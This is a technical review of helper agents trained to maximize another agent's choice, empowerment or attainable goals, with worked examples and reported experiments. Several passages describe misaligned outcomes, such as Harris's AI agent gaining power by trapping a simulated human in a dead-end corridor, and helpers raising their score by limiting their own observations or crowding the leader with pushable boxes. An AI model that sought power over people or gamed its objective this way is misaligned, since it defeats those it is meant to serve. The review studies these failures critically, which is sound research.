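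A choice score is a single number, so it ranks every pair of situations. For pairs like this one, any ranking will be wrong for some goals. To do better, the helper needs to know something about what the leader might want.

How much opening a door helps the leader depends on where its goal is likely to be. Suppose a closed door leaves the leader 6 of the 14 cells on a grid. If the goal is equally likely to be in any cell, the chance that the leader can reach it rises from 43 to 100 per cent when the door opens. If the goal is 90 per cent likely to be on the leader's side, the chance rises by only 10 percentage points. Discrete choice, at a long enough horizon, rises from 6 to 14 in both cases.

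Now suppose that the open door blocks one of the six near cells. The leader can then reach 13 cells instead of 6, so a helper that counts cells would still open the door. If all cells are equally likely to hold the goal, opening the door raises the chance that the leader can reach it to 93 per cent. But if the goal is 90 per cent likely to be on the near side, and equally likely to be in each of the six cells there, opening the door lowers that chance from 90 to 85 per cent. In this layout, the helper does harm whenever the goal is more than about 86 per cent likely to be on the near side.

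*Be Considerate* (2021) describes a reward that can take such beliefs into account. It rewards an acting agent for leaving others able to start various tasks, with each task weighted by its probability. If a finite number of tasks are all equally likely, the reward is proportional to the number that others could start. Counting options is therefore the special case where the helper has no information about which ones matter. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) proposes the same formula as a way for AI agents to protect others' agency.

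### When another agent provides the options

The theorem concerns options that an agent gets through its own actions. Adding a helper puts a second agent in the environment, and the second agent's options can affect the value of the first agent's options.

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, tested this in experiments he reported on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In a maze of 31 cells, an agent called H represents a human and an agent called A represents a powerful AI. H first learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions while A is still untrained. Harris then freezes H's policies and trains A against them, with reward functions that are independent of H's. This order reflects the assumption that a powerful AI would learn much faster than a person.

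Harris computed a two-agent version of POWER for all 961 combinations of positions. H had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and A stood in a dead end, and the least when A stood at a junction. Overall, the two agents' POWER was negatively correlated, even though their goals were unrelated. Harris had found the same pattern on a grid of nine cells.

Neither agent could block the other in this version, so A's position did not affect which cells H could enter. Counting H's reachable cells would therefore not have revealed the conflict.

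However, some of the conflict probably comes from how Harris assigned rewards. Each combination of the two positions has its own random reward, so whenever A moves, H faces a completely different set of rewards. Most human goals don't change this way. For example, someone who wants a cup from the kitchen still wants it after a robot crosses the hall.

Harris then barred the agents from occupying the same cell. With a low discount factor, this eased the conflict, because both agents lost POWER when adjacent and so shared an interest in keeping apart. With a higher discount factor, it made the conflict worse, and A's POWER was highest where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. Harris describes the findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

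These results are a warning about helpers that also have their own goals. A helper whose entire reward is the leader's choice gains nothing by trapping the leader in a corridor. The conflict in Harris's experiments also disappeared when both agents had identical rewards. Tarsney similarly argues that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If a group of friends would all accept any pizza topping that one of them suggested, each friend has complete power over the order. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does at least partly limit another's. This may still happen between a leader and a bystander, even if the helper gives way to the leader.

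Unlike an agent that seeks choice for itself, a helper that provides choice for someone else also has no reason to stop. A leader that keeps its options open for its own purposes will give some of them up when it is time to act, but the helper's reward treats those options as the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy construct a simple example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* in which a reward function that only slightly confuses means with ends produces severe misalignment. By contrast, the helper's reward consists entirely of something that is a means for the leader.

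### Options the leader can use

A new option is worth little to a leader that doesn't know about it. In Turner and colleagues' example of a lottery, some ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win.

They suggest calculating POWER from the policies an agent knows instead of the optimal ones. In their example, an agent could end up in any of five final states, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. If the rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows every route gets 5/6 on average, one that knows only the three easy routes gets 3/4, and one that acts at random gets 1/2.

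A frozen leader can't improve its knowledge. Suppose the grid leader had trained with the door always shut and an apple on the near side. At the doorway, heading back towards that apple might have a value of 1, and stepping forward would still have a value of 0. If these were its only two actions and $\beta = 2$, it would go through the open door about 12 per cent of the time, and it would learn nothing from what it found there.

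Discrete choice would still give the helper full credit for opening the door, while entropic choice would reflect how rarely this leader went through it. Entropic choice therefore suits a frozen leader, but works less well with one that can still learn. For example, someone who has found the library locked every day may have stopped trying the door, and a helper that relies on their current habits would have little reason to unlock it.

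Franzmeyer and colleagues' training setups mostly avoided this problem. The grid leader learned to go through the open door before the helper's training began. The foraging leader had trained with a partner that cooperated for a shared reward, so it already knew how to use help. In tag, the leader trained without helpers and could not observe them later, but it needed no new skill to benefit when they obstructed its pursuers. The exception was the grid runs in which both agents learned at once, where the leader did not yet know how to use the door.

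### Checking the score against reward

Franzmeyer and colleagues checked in two ways whether their scores measure what they should. On the grid, they calculated all three scores for every cell, with the leader alone and moving at random. As expected, the scores were generally higher in open areas and lowest in a dead end. This shows that the scores reflect how much room the leader has, but not that more room helps it reach a goal, because a leader that moves at random has no goal.

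In the foraging game and in tag, they compared the leader's immediate choice in a condition where it earned little reward with a condition where it earned a lot. In foraging, the leader had a randomly acting partner in the low-reward condition and a cooperative one in the high-reward condition, and the figures for choice are averages over 100 episodes. Immediate choice is shown as a percentage of its maximum:

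| Game | Measure | Low-reward condition | High-reward condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Immediate choice | 19.1% | 55.3% |
| Foraging | Normalized reward | 4.0% | 94.3% |
| Tag | Immediate choice | 26.9% | 56.7% |
| Tag | Reward | −7.55 | −2.11 |

The leader's choice was two to three times as high in the conditions where it did well. This is weak support for the argument, because each game has only two data points. Replacing a random partner with a cooperative one changes almost everything about an episode, including where the leader goes and how long it has to wait. Any quantity that differed between the two conditions in the predicted direction would have passed the same test. The averages also don't show whether, with the same partner, the leader earns more in episodes where it has more choice.

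Part of the effect may come from reward increasing choice. A foraging leader waiting beside an apple for its partner has low immediate choice, because waiting is clearly its best action. Once the two have eaten the apple, the leader may have several others to head for, which would raise its immediate choice.

Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that a leader with more choice can earn more reward, and on that basis they present the comparison as evidence that immediate choice is a good estimate of the leader's choice. It would therefore be circular to use the same comparison to support that assumption, which the case for the helper depends on.

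The training runs in the foraging game are somewhat more informative. The leader's immediate choice and reward rose together as the helper learned, and because the leader's policy was frozen, the improvement must have come from the helper. But any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, even if neither causes the other. A stronger test would pair one frozen leader with many helpers, including some that raise its immediate choice in ways unrelated to its goal, and measure whether its reward still rises.

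## Empowerment as a measure of a partner's options

The choice scores measure how widely the leader's future states spread out, but the leader may not control which of those states it reaches. Empowerment measures that control. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines it as the capacity of a communication channel whose input is the agent's actions and whose output is what the agent senses some steps later. The capacity is the most information that the output can carry, on average, about the input.

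For a horizon of $n$ steps, with the leader's state standing in for what it senses, this is

$$\mathcal{E}^n_L(s_t) = \max_{p(a_L^n)} I(a_L^n;\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

where $a_L^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions by the leader. The maximum runs over every possible way of picking such sequences at random. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same result has an empowerment of zero. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two results has 1 bit.

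Suppose the leader stands at a faulty door and can either try it or stay put. Whenever the leader tries the door, it opens half the time. The information that the leader's action carries about where it ends up depends on how often it tries:

| Leader tries the door | Entropic choice | Information from action to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half the time | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
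| 40 per cent of the time | 0.72 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Never | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The last column shows the leader's effective empowerment, which is the information its actions carry under the policy it actually follows. Its empowerment is the highest effective empowerment it could have under any policy, about 0.32 bits, and is the same in every row. Empowerment therefore describes what the leader could do, regardless of the policy it follows. A leader that always tries the door has the highest entropic choice in the table, but its action gives no information about where it will end up, because that depends only on whether the door opens.

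Empowerment is easier to calculate when actions have deterministic results. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv consider an agent on an infinite empty grid that can step in four directions or stay still. The agent can reach 5 cells within one step, 13 within two and 61 within five, and its empowerment is the logarithm of that number. Empowerment here equals the logarithm of discrete choice, as long as the agent's policy gives every action some probability.

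Adding a box that the agent can't move to the grid slightly lowers empowerment nearby, because the box blocks some paths. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, or from 61 distinguishable outcomes to about 221. The agent can't reach any more cells than before, but the same final cell now counts separately for each place the box might be. The gain disappears if the agent can't sense the box.

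A designer who builds a helper to maximize a leader's empowerment must decide which parts of the environment count toward it. If box positions count, the helper can raise its score by surrounding the leader with boxes to push.

### When noise counts as choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues use the definition of mutual information to connect empowerment to entropic choice. If the leader's actions follow its own policy, then

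$$I(a_L^n;\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t) = \underbrace{H(s_{t+n} \mid s_t)}_{\text{entropic choice}} - \underbrace{H(s_{t+n} \mid a_L^n,\, s_t)}_{\text{remaining randomness}}$$

The left side is effective empowerment. When transitions are deterministic, the leader's actions determine the outcome, so the last term is zero and effective empowerment equals entropic choice.

The two measures differ when the environment is noisy. Suppose the leader picks between two actions with equal probability. On a slippery floor, either action sends it at random to one of the same eight states. On a firm floor, the two actions lead to two different states.

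| Floor | Entropic choice | Remaining randomness | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Firm | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A helper that maximizes entropic choice would prefer the slippery floor, where the leader has no control at all. A helper that maximizes discrete choice would also prefer it, because eight states are reachable there instead of two. Immediate choice is 1 bit on both floors, so a helper that maximizes it would be indifferent. Of the four helpers, only the one that maximizes empowerment would prefer the firm floor.

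Conditioning on the helper's actions doesn't solve this problem. It removes the randomness in the helper's actions but not in their effects. If the helper pours oil on the floor, for example, the partner may still slip unpredictably. Moves on the 2022 grid are deterministic, so those experiments couldn't reveal this weakness. A robot in a house would encounter plenty of randomness, including the unpredictable movements of other people.

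### What the helper has to know

Measuring the leader's empowerment requires knowing its actions as well as its positions. A leader that moves to each of eight cells equally often might have eight reliable actions, or it might be sliding around on a slippery floor whatever it does. The record of positions is the same in both cases, but the empowerment is 3 bits in the first and zero in the second.

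Franzmeyer and colleagues chose entropy because a helper can estimate it from observed transitions, without knowing the leader's action set or using a simulator. However, the helper can mistake noise for options.

The maximization adds computation because it has to find the best probability distribution over all possible action sequences. Du and colleagues note that a standard algorithm does this exactly for small problems, but not for long horizons or many states and actions. Effective empowerment avoids the search because it uses only the leader's current policy. The helper still needs to know the leader's actions, but it can work from recorded behaviour instead of a simulator.

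### A companion in a dungeon

One of the first helpers built on another agent's empowerment was a computer-game character. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, wanted a companion that could support a player without a script for every situation. The player is the leader here. At each turn, the companion predicts what might follow each of its possible actions and picks the action with the highest expected value of

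$$0.5\,\mathcal{E}_L + 0.2\,\mathcal{E}_h + 0.3\,\mathcal{E}_{h \to L}$$

The first term is the leader's empowerment and the second is the companion's own. The third, transfer empowerment, measures how much the companion's actions could affect what the leader senses. Unlike the helper in the 2022 paper, the companion also values its own options.

The researchers tested it in a small dungeon game with rooms, corridors and enemies that shoot. Death reduces empowerment to zero because a dead character's actions change nothing, so the companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the leader. It also followed the leader through a narrow corridor. Its own empowerment was lower there than in an open room, so without the transfer term it would have stayed behind. When enemies threatened both characters, the companion sacrificed itself if the leader had only one health point left. If the leader could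 survive a hit, the companion escaped first and then came to the rescue.

With a planning horizon of two moves, the basic formula led the companion to ignore attacks on a leader who could survive more than two hits, because losing health had no effect on what the leader could do. The revised model makes a wounded character's actions fail more often. Empowerment then drops gradually as health falls, which gives the companion a reason to prevent injuries as well as death.

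The companion also kept out of the leader's line of fire, because it assumed the leader was as likely to attack it as to take any other action. The researchers corrected this by excluding leader actions that would probably kill the companion. A helper that measures the leader's options by considering every possible action may need a similar correction, or it will plan around actions the leader would never take.

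The researchers demonstrated the companion in scenes they designed, with weights they tuned by experiment. They didn't measure whether human players won more often or enjoyed its help. A follow-up, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), uses the same approach to create enemies that try to reduce the player's empowerment. The paper predicts that these enemies will behave sensibly in games where progress towards the goal gives the player more options. The companion should also be helpful in such games.

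Transfer empowerment and social influence both reward an agent's influence over another agent, not the other agent's options. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) compares the two. Social influence, which Jaques and colleagues proposed as a reward in 2019, is the mutual information between one agent's actions and another's. Van der Heiden and colleagues' version of transfer empowerment is the most information that one agent's action could carry about another's next action, so an agent can score highly without varying what it does. They add it to a shared task reward so that teammates learn to respond to each other. Neither measure requires the influence to benefit anyone. A helper that could lock the leader in or let it out at will would have great influence over the leader, but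 the leader would have no more control over its own future.

### Clearing blocks for a trapped leader

Du and colleagues (2020) brought empowerment into reinforcement learning for assistance. Their helper's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_L$$

where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers anything else the helper should care about, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight on the leader's empowerment.

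The first test uses a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated leader, either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre behind four. The leader heads straight for a goal cell that the helper can't identify. The leader can't move the blocks, but the helper can shift them into adjacent free cells. A trial fails if the leader hasn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

The helper estimates empowerment by sampling 1,000 futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the leader and the blocks. It assumes that the leader can move into any free cell next to it. This estimate is close to discrete choice for a leader that moves at random, so the results support counting reachable states as much as the full definition of empowerment.

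Du and colleagues compared this helper with an oracle that knows the goal and with helpers that infer the goal from the leader's moves. They also tested a cheaper substitute for empowerment, the variance of the final states in the sampled futures. They ran 100 trials with random goals:

| Helper | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
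| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference always succeeded, and was faster than empowerment, when its list of candidate goals was short and included the true goal. When the list was long or wrong, it sometimes failed and could not recover. The helper would push a block onto the goal, and the leader would wait beside it. Because the leader had stopped moving, the helper learned nothing more about the goal and left the block there. The empowerment helper would move such a block, because the block restricts the leader wherever the goal is.

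The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes goal inference look faster than it was. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, the helper that considered every cell would average about 501 steps in the centre instead of 2.27. A leader with the empowerment helper still needed about two and a half times as many steps there as one with the oracle, because the empowerment helper cleared space in general instead of clearing a path to the goal.

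The setup favours empowerment in two ways. The leader starts trapped, so almost any extra freedom is useful, and its goals are random, so no part of the grid is worth prioritizing. The results are weaker evidence of how well empowerment works when the leader can already move freely and usually has one of a few goals.

### Variance as a substitute

Du and colleagues developed the variance measure for continuous environments, where estimating empowerment takes too long. It is quick to compute but has the same weakness as entropic choice. A reviewer of their paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave the example of a robotic wheelchair at a busy road. Its user almost certainly reaches the other side at a pedestrian crossing, but crossing elsewhere has many possible outcomes, so the variance is higher there. Du and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that the measure assumes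 the same amount of noise everywhere.

Variance also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. A leader that can reach only the positions −10 and +10 on a line, with equal probability, has a variance of 100. If it can reach any of the 11 whole-number positions from −5 to +5 with equal probability, the variance is 10. A helper trained on variance would prefer the two distant positions. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that the method opened the door in their grid only at some horizons. They suspect another cause, which is that the substitute mixes the empowerment of both agents.

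The same substitute also helped people in a difficult game. Twenty participants tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot program that could override their controls. Each played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only to land successfully and 50 with one that also received a small variance bonus. The average success rate was 17 per cent without the bonus and 33 per cent with it. The bonus led the copilot to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

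Both copilots received a reward for landing at the goal, though, and could see the player's last 20 inputs. As the NeurIPS reviewer pointed out, they could have inferred from those inputs where the player was heading. The study therefore shows that an empowerment-like bonus can improve a helper that has a task reward, but not how well the bonus would work alone. Participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier, with an agreement rating of 6.4 out of 7, against 5.55 for the copilot without it. They also reported more control over the lander, 4.7 against 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. With only 20 participants, the study can't settle whether people felt more in control.

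### Effective empowerment at larger scale

The contrastive method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) maximizes the leader's effective empowerment. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_L, \pi_h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_L^t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. Klyubin and colleagues' definition considers a whole sequence of actions, but this one considers only the leader's current action. It then adds up the information over time, so the helper also has a reason to work towards situations in which the leader's later actions will matter.

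This formula uses the leader's actual policy, so the helper concentrates on outcomes the leader's usual behaviour can affect. The researchers see this as an advantage over methods that try to make every state reachable. But as with entropic choice, a door the leader never tries adds nothing to the score.

In Overcooked, the researchers also tested a helper that infers a reward from the simulated cook's behaviour and then pursues it. It scored 39 in the cramped kitchen, well below the random helper. In a third kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, the contrastive helper scored 72, the reward-inferring helper 60, the random helper 59 and the variance-based helper 37. Inferring a reward therefore scored at most one point more than acting at random, although a better inference method might do more.

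In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the helper waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. Finishing the fuller pot might have produced a dish sooner, but adding to the cook's pot increased the effect of the cook's action, which is what the objective encourages.

In one further test on the block grid, a helper that maximized the leader's empowerment only at the next step did much worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9. In another, leaving the helper's own action out of the networks' inputs also hurt learning, especially with many blocks. The researchers suggest that knowing this action removes noise from the estimate, much as conditioning on the helper's actions removes its movements from entropic choice.

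The method assumes that both agents observe the same state. If the helper could limit its own observations, it might raise its score without giving the leader more control. For example, a robot with a camera might look away from whatever the leader can't influence.

### A link between empowerment and reward

The 2024 paper also proves a theorem that connects effective empowerment to the leader's success. For a Boltzmann-rational leader and a discount factor close enough to 1,

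$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is the leader's average reward across possible goals, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $e$ is about 2.718. The result sets a minimum for the average reward. With $\beta = 10$ and information measured in natural logarithms, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.14. Raising it to 1 doubles the minimum to 0.27.

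A leader's reward can fall even when its guaranteed minimum rises. For example, its average reward could drop from 0.6 to 0.4 while its effective empowerment rises from 0.25 to 1, and the theorem would still hold. The guarantee is also weaker for leaders that choose better, because it weakens as $\beta$ grows.

The theorem assumes that the leader's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable under some pair of policies. An assumption like the first makes it reasonable to count options when nobody knows which ones matter. The researchers note that other distributions of goals would need a correction term favouring the states that matter more often. A helper could apply that correction only if it knew something about the leader's likely goals.

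The proof also uses "empowerment" in a fairly indirect sense. As the discount factor approaches 1, the later state is so far ahead that no single action still affects it directly. An action carries information about that state only because it is evidence of the leader's goal, which shapes where the leader spends its time. Similarly, seeing someone turn towards the library may help predict where they will be next month, because it suggests that they are a reader. This differs from the control a helper provides by moving a block, so the theorem is weak support for helpers that work over ten steps or so.

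### Helpers that give up their own control

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to continuous systems with many agents. It treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and other agents' actions as interference. Each agent in turn adjusts how it would spread its effort across possible actions, given what the others are doing, until none can gain from a further change. To make this fast enough, the method approximates the system's response to small actions as linear, which requires a model of how the system moves.

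An egoistic agent acts to raise its own empowerment at the next step, and an altruistic agent acts to raise another agent's. The altruistic agent is a helper as this report uses the term, but it calculates each action instead of learning a policy by trial and error.

In the simplest test, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums. Each agent can twist only its own hinge, and its empowerment measures its influence over its own angle. Empowerment is high when a pendulum is upright, since a small push there has a large effect on where it goes next. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing itself upright and hold the other back through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, they could swing upright together.

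When the researchers then made the right-hand agent altruistic, the left-hand agent reached the upright position over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it couldn't under purely egoistic control. Giving the helper more torque extended that range further. The helper lifted its partner without being instructed to, because that was how it could increase its partner's control.

The second test is a simulated flock in which each member tends to turn the way its neighbours are heading. Shah and colleagues chose one of 100 agents as the leader and had all the others maximize the leader's empowerment over its own heading. The leader's empowerment rose. The others gave up their own freedom of direction and lined up with one another, while the leader moved in the opposite direction.

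Neither the pendulums nor the flock had a task to complete. The results show that a helper can give another agent more control in a continuous system, sometimes to the helper's own disadvantage, but they don't show whether the leader could use that control to achieve a goal.

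## Counting attainable goals instead of reachable states

A leader surrounded by boxes it can push has high empowerment, even if it doesn't care where the boxes end up. Choice scores have the same weakness, because a state adds to them whether or not anyone would want to be in it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a clean room. People care whether the room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies. A full description of the room would record every speck, so most differences between its states matter to nobody.

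Welfare economists encountered this problem earlier. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2016; first published in 1990) shows that any ranking of freedom that satisfies three plausible axioms must be based on the number of available options. Pattanaik and Xu call this principle naive. Many later writers argued that a measure of freedom should also account for the preferences people have or could have.

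*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) counts goals instead of states. Its score, attainment power, uses the probability that the leader would reach each goal on a list if it tried. The helper doesn't need to know which of these goals the leader has.

### From goals to a score

A goal here is a set of states, such as all the states in which the leader is in the kitchen. For each goal $g$, the helper estimates how likely the leader is to reach it from the current state $s$, with a discount for delay:

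$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if the episode ends in } s \text{ outside } g \\ \gamma_L\, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The expectation assumes that the leader is pursuing $g$, while the helper follows a policy that doesn't depend on $g$. With a leader's discount factor $\gamma_L$ of 0.99, a goal that the leader is certain to reach in ten steps counts as 0.90. Attainment power combines these values:

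$$A_L(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

The exponent $\zeta$ favours reliability. Suppose the leader has two actions, each outcome is a goal, and $\zeta$ is 2. If each action always leads to its own outcome, the sum is 2 × 1² = 2. If each action instead leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, so that four outcomes are possible in total, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

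| Score | Two sure outcomes | Four coin-toss outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | 2 states | 4 states |
| Entropic choice, if the leader picks at random | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Attainment power | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Whether the sure outcomes are better depends on what the leader wants. If it is equally likely to want any of the four outcomes, it succeeds half the time in both situations. An exponent of 2 can even give a higher score to the situation in which the leader succeeds less often. If four actions each produced their own outcome 60 per cent of the time and otherwise failed, the leader would succeed 60 per cent of the time, but the sum would be only 1.44, compared with 2 for the two sure outcomes. A helper would therefore prefer the two sure outcomes. People may value being able to count on a result, but the exponent builds that preference into the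 score whether or not the leader has it.

The exponent stops noise from counting as choice. On the slippery floor from the earlier comparison, the leader reaches each of eight states with probability 1/8 whatever it does. If each state is a goal and the exponent is 2, attainment power is −3 bits there and 1 bit on the firm floor. If the leader could reach all eight states reliably, attainment power would be 3 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) recommends an exponent of 2 partly because of this symmetry between full control and pure chance.

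The 2026 paper derives the formula from a set of axioms in which an unreachable goal adds nothing to the score, and shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score. Delaying every goal equally must also not change which of two situations ranks higher. Together with some more technical axioms, these imply that the helper must raise each probability to a power above 1. The logarithm follows from a further requirement that scores add up when the leader plays two independent games at once. Anyone who rejects the preference for more attainable goals can therefore reject the exponent and still count goals.

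### A helper that fetches a key

Heitzig and Potham tested the score in a small gridworld in 2025. The leader's goal is to reach a green square behind a locked door. The leader can't open the door, but the helper can fetch a key and unlock it. The helper doesn't know the leader's goal and treats every open cell as a possible goal.

Training used tabular Q-learning in two phases. The first phase produced a model of how the leader would act for each possible goal cell. The simulated leader received a reward for reaching the cell, plus a bonus for moving closer to it, which sped up learning. In the second phase, this model stayed fixed while the helper learned its policy. After each step, the helper estimated the leader's chance of reaching each open cell, squared these values and added them up to get $X$. The helper's reward was $-X^{-1.1}$, so the same increase in $X$ raised the reward more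 when the leader had few attainable goals. Both agents had a discount factor of 0.99.

The researchers ran the training five times with different random seeds. In all five runs, the helper picked up the key, carried it over and unlocked the door. It then moved out of the way, because standing in the passage would have kept the leader from reaching the cells beyond.

This task is harder than standing on a switch because fetching the key doesn't help the leader until the helper also opens the door. But the researchers didn't compare the helper with one trained on a different score, and discrete choice would probably have rewarded the same behaviour. When every cell is a goal and the leader can reach each one reliably, attainment power without discounting equals the logarithm of the number of reachable cells. The test shows that a helper can learn from attainment power, but not that it works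 better than counting states. The 2026 paper adds theory but no new experiments.

### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case where the two approaches give different results. Heitzig co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment of attainment power, but anyone can check its example by counting.

The leader stands in a hub connected to four rooms. There is also a board with seven on-off switches. At each of three steps, the leader can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. Once it enters a room, it stays there. It has four possible goals, each of which is to enter a particular room. The helper can either open the rooms and freeze the switches, or make the switches work and keep the rooms shut.

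When the switches work, the leader can flip one of the seven switches or leave the board unchanged at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different paths through the states over three steps. Empowerment is the logarithm of that number, 9 bits. When the rooms are open, the leader can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hub throughout. That makes only 13 paths, or about 3.7 bits. A helper that maximizes empowerment would therefore choose the board, which leaves the leader unable to achieve any of its goals.

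Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole paths, which gives a higher total than counting only final states, as Klyubin and colleagues did. Counting final states would give 6 bits for the board and 2.3 bits for the rooms, so the helper's preference would be the same.

The example is also an objection to the choice scores in the 2022 paper. The calculation here is this report's own and assumes a leader that picks among its 12 actions at random. With working switches, the leader can end up with none on (one way), one on (7 ways), two on (21 ways) or three on (35 ways), which makes 64 possible end states. With open rooms, it has five possible end states: the hub and the four rooms.

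| Score | Working switches | Open rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, over whole paths | 9 bits | 3.7 bits |
| Discrete choice after 3 steps | 64 states | 5 states |
| Entropic choice after 3 steps | 5.1 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Goals the leader can attain | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A leader with a goal might not act at random, but the board can still score higher. If a Boltzmann-rational leader has learned that the rooms are shut, all 12 actions are equally worthless to it, so it chooses each with equal probability, which maximizes its immediate choice. With the rooms open, it would prefer one action, and its immediate choice in the hub would be lower. A leader that kept trying its favourite room would instead have low entropic and immediate choice on the board.

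Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the problem affects helpers like the one in the 2022 paper whenever the leader can control more features of its surroundings than it has goals. The 2022 door grid had few such features, so the experiment was unlikely to expose the problem.

However, the switches are useless only for the goals on the list. Somebody who wanted a particular pattern of lights would need them. Heitzig and Potham also discuss a version of attainment power in which every state is a possible goal, so no separate list is needed. Here, ignoring the discount for delay, a leader that could reach each state reliably would have an attainment power of 6 bits with the switches and 2.3 with the rooms, so the helper would choose the board again. Attainment power improves on a count of states in this example only because somebody has specified which states matter.

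### What an observer could learn about the goal

To connect attainment power with empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues introduce goal revelation, the mutual information between the leader's goal and its path. It measures how much an observer would learn about the goal from watching the leader. If the four goals are equally likely and the rooms are open, goal revelation is 2 bits, because the room the leader enters identifies its goal. If the rooms are shut, a leader that keeps trying to enter one stays in the hub whatever its goal, so its path reveals nothing about the goal.

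They prove that attainment power sets a minimum for goal revelation. They also prove that goal revelation can't exceed the information that the leader's actual behaviour carries into its path, and that this information can't exceed empowerment.

The lower bound holds because, if the leader usually attains its goal, an observer who guesses that the goal it attained was the one it was pursuing will seldom be wrong. This argument requires that all goals be equally likely and that no path attain two of them. The middle bound holds because the goal can affect the path only through the leader's actions. The last bound holds because empowerment is a maximum over every way the leader could behave, including the way it actually behaves.

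None of these bounds holds in reverse. The switch board has high empowerment and no goal revelation. Goal revelation can also be high when the leader never attains its goal. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and each works 90 per cent of the time. If users are equally likely to want either drink, the result reveals 0.9 bits about what they wanted. If someone swaps the wiring, so that the tea button produces coffee and the coffee button produces tea, the result still reveals 0.9 bits to an observer who knows about the swap, but nobody gets the drink they wanted. Real users would soon learn to press the other button, but the proof assumes that the leader keeps acting as before.

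The researchers also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the leader had one move, eight actions and five possible outcomes, all of which counted as goals. The bounds held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits, and the lower bound given by attainment power averaged 0.274 bits.

The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and on both goal revelation and the guaranteed minimum in 41.8 per cent. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated scores would agree on the best state only about 2 per cent of the time, so this agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. Most disagreements were also small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile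 for empowerment.

A helper that maximized empowerment would therefore have done fairly well in these environments. But every outcome was one of the leader's possible goals, so nothing like the switch board could distract it. Even so, the measures agreed less as the researchers added actions and outcomes. The simulation doesn't show how often real settings contain enough irrelevant features to mislead a helper.

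### What the helper needs to know

Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid helper needed only a record of how the leader moved. A helper that maximizes attainment power needs a list of candidate goals, a model of how the leader would pursue each one, and a model of how both agents' actions affect the world.

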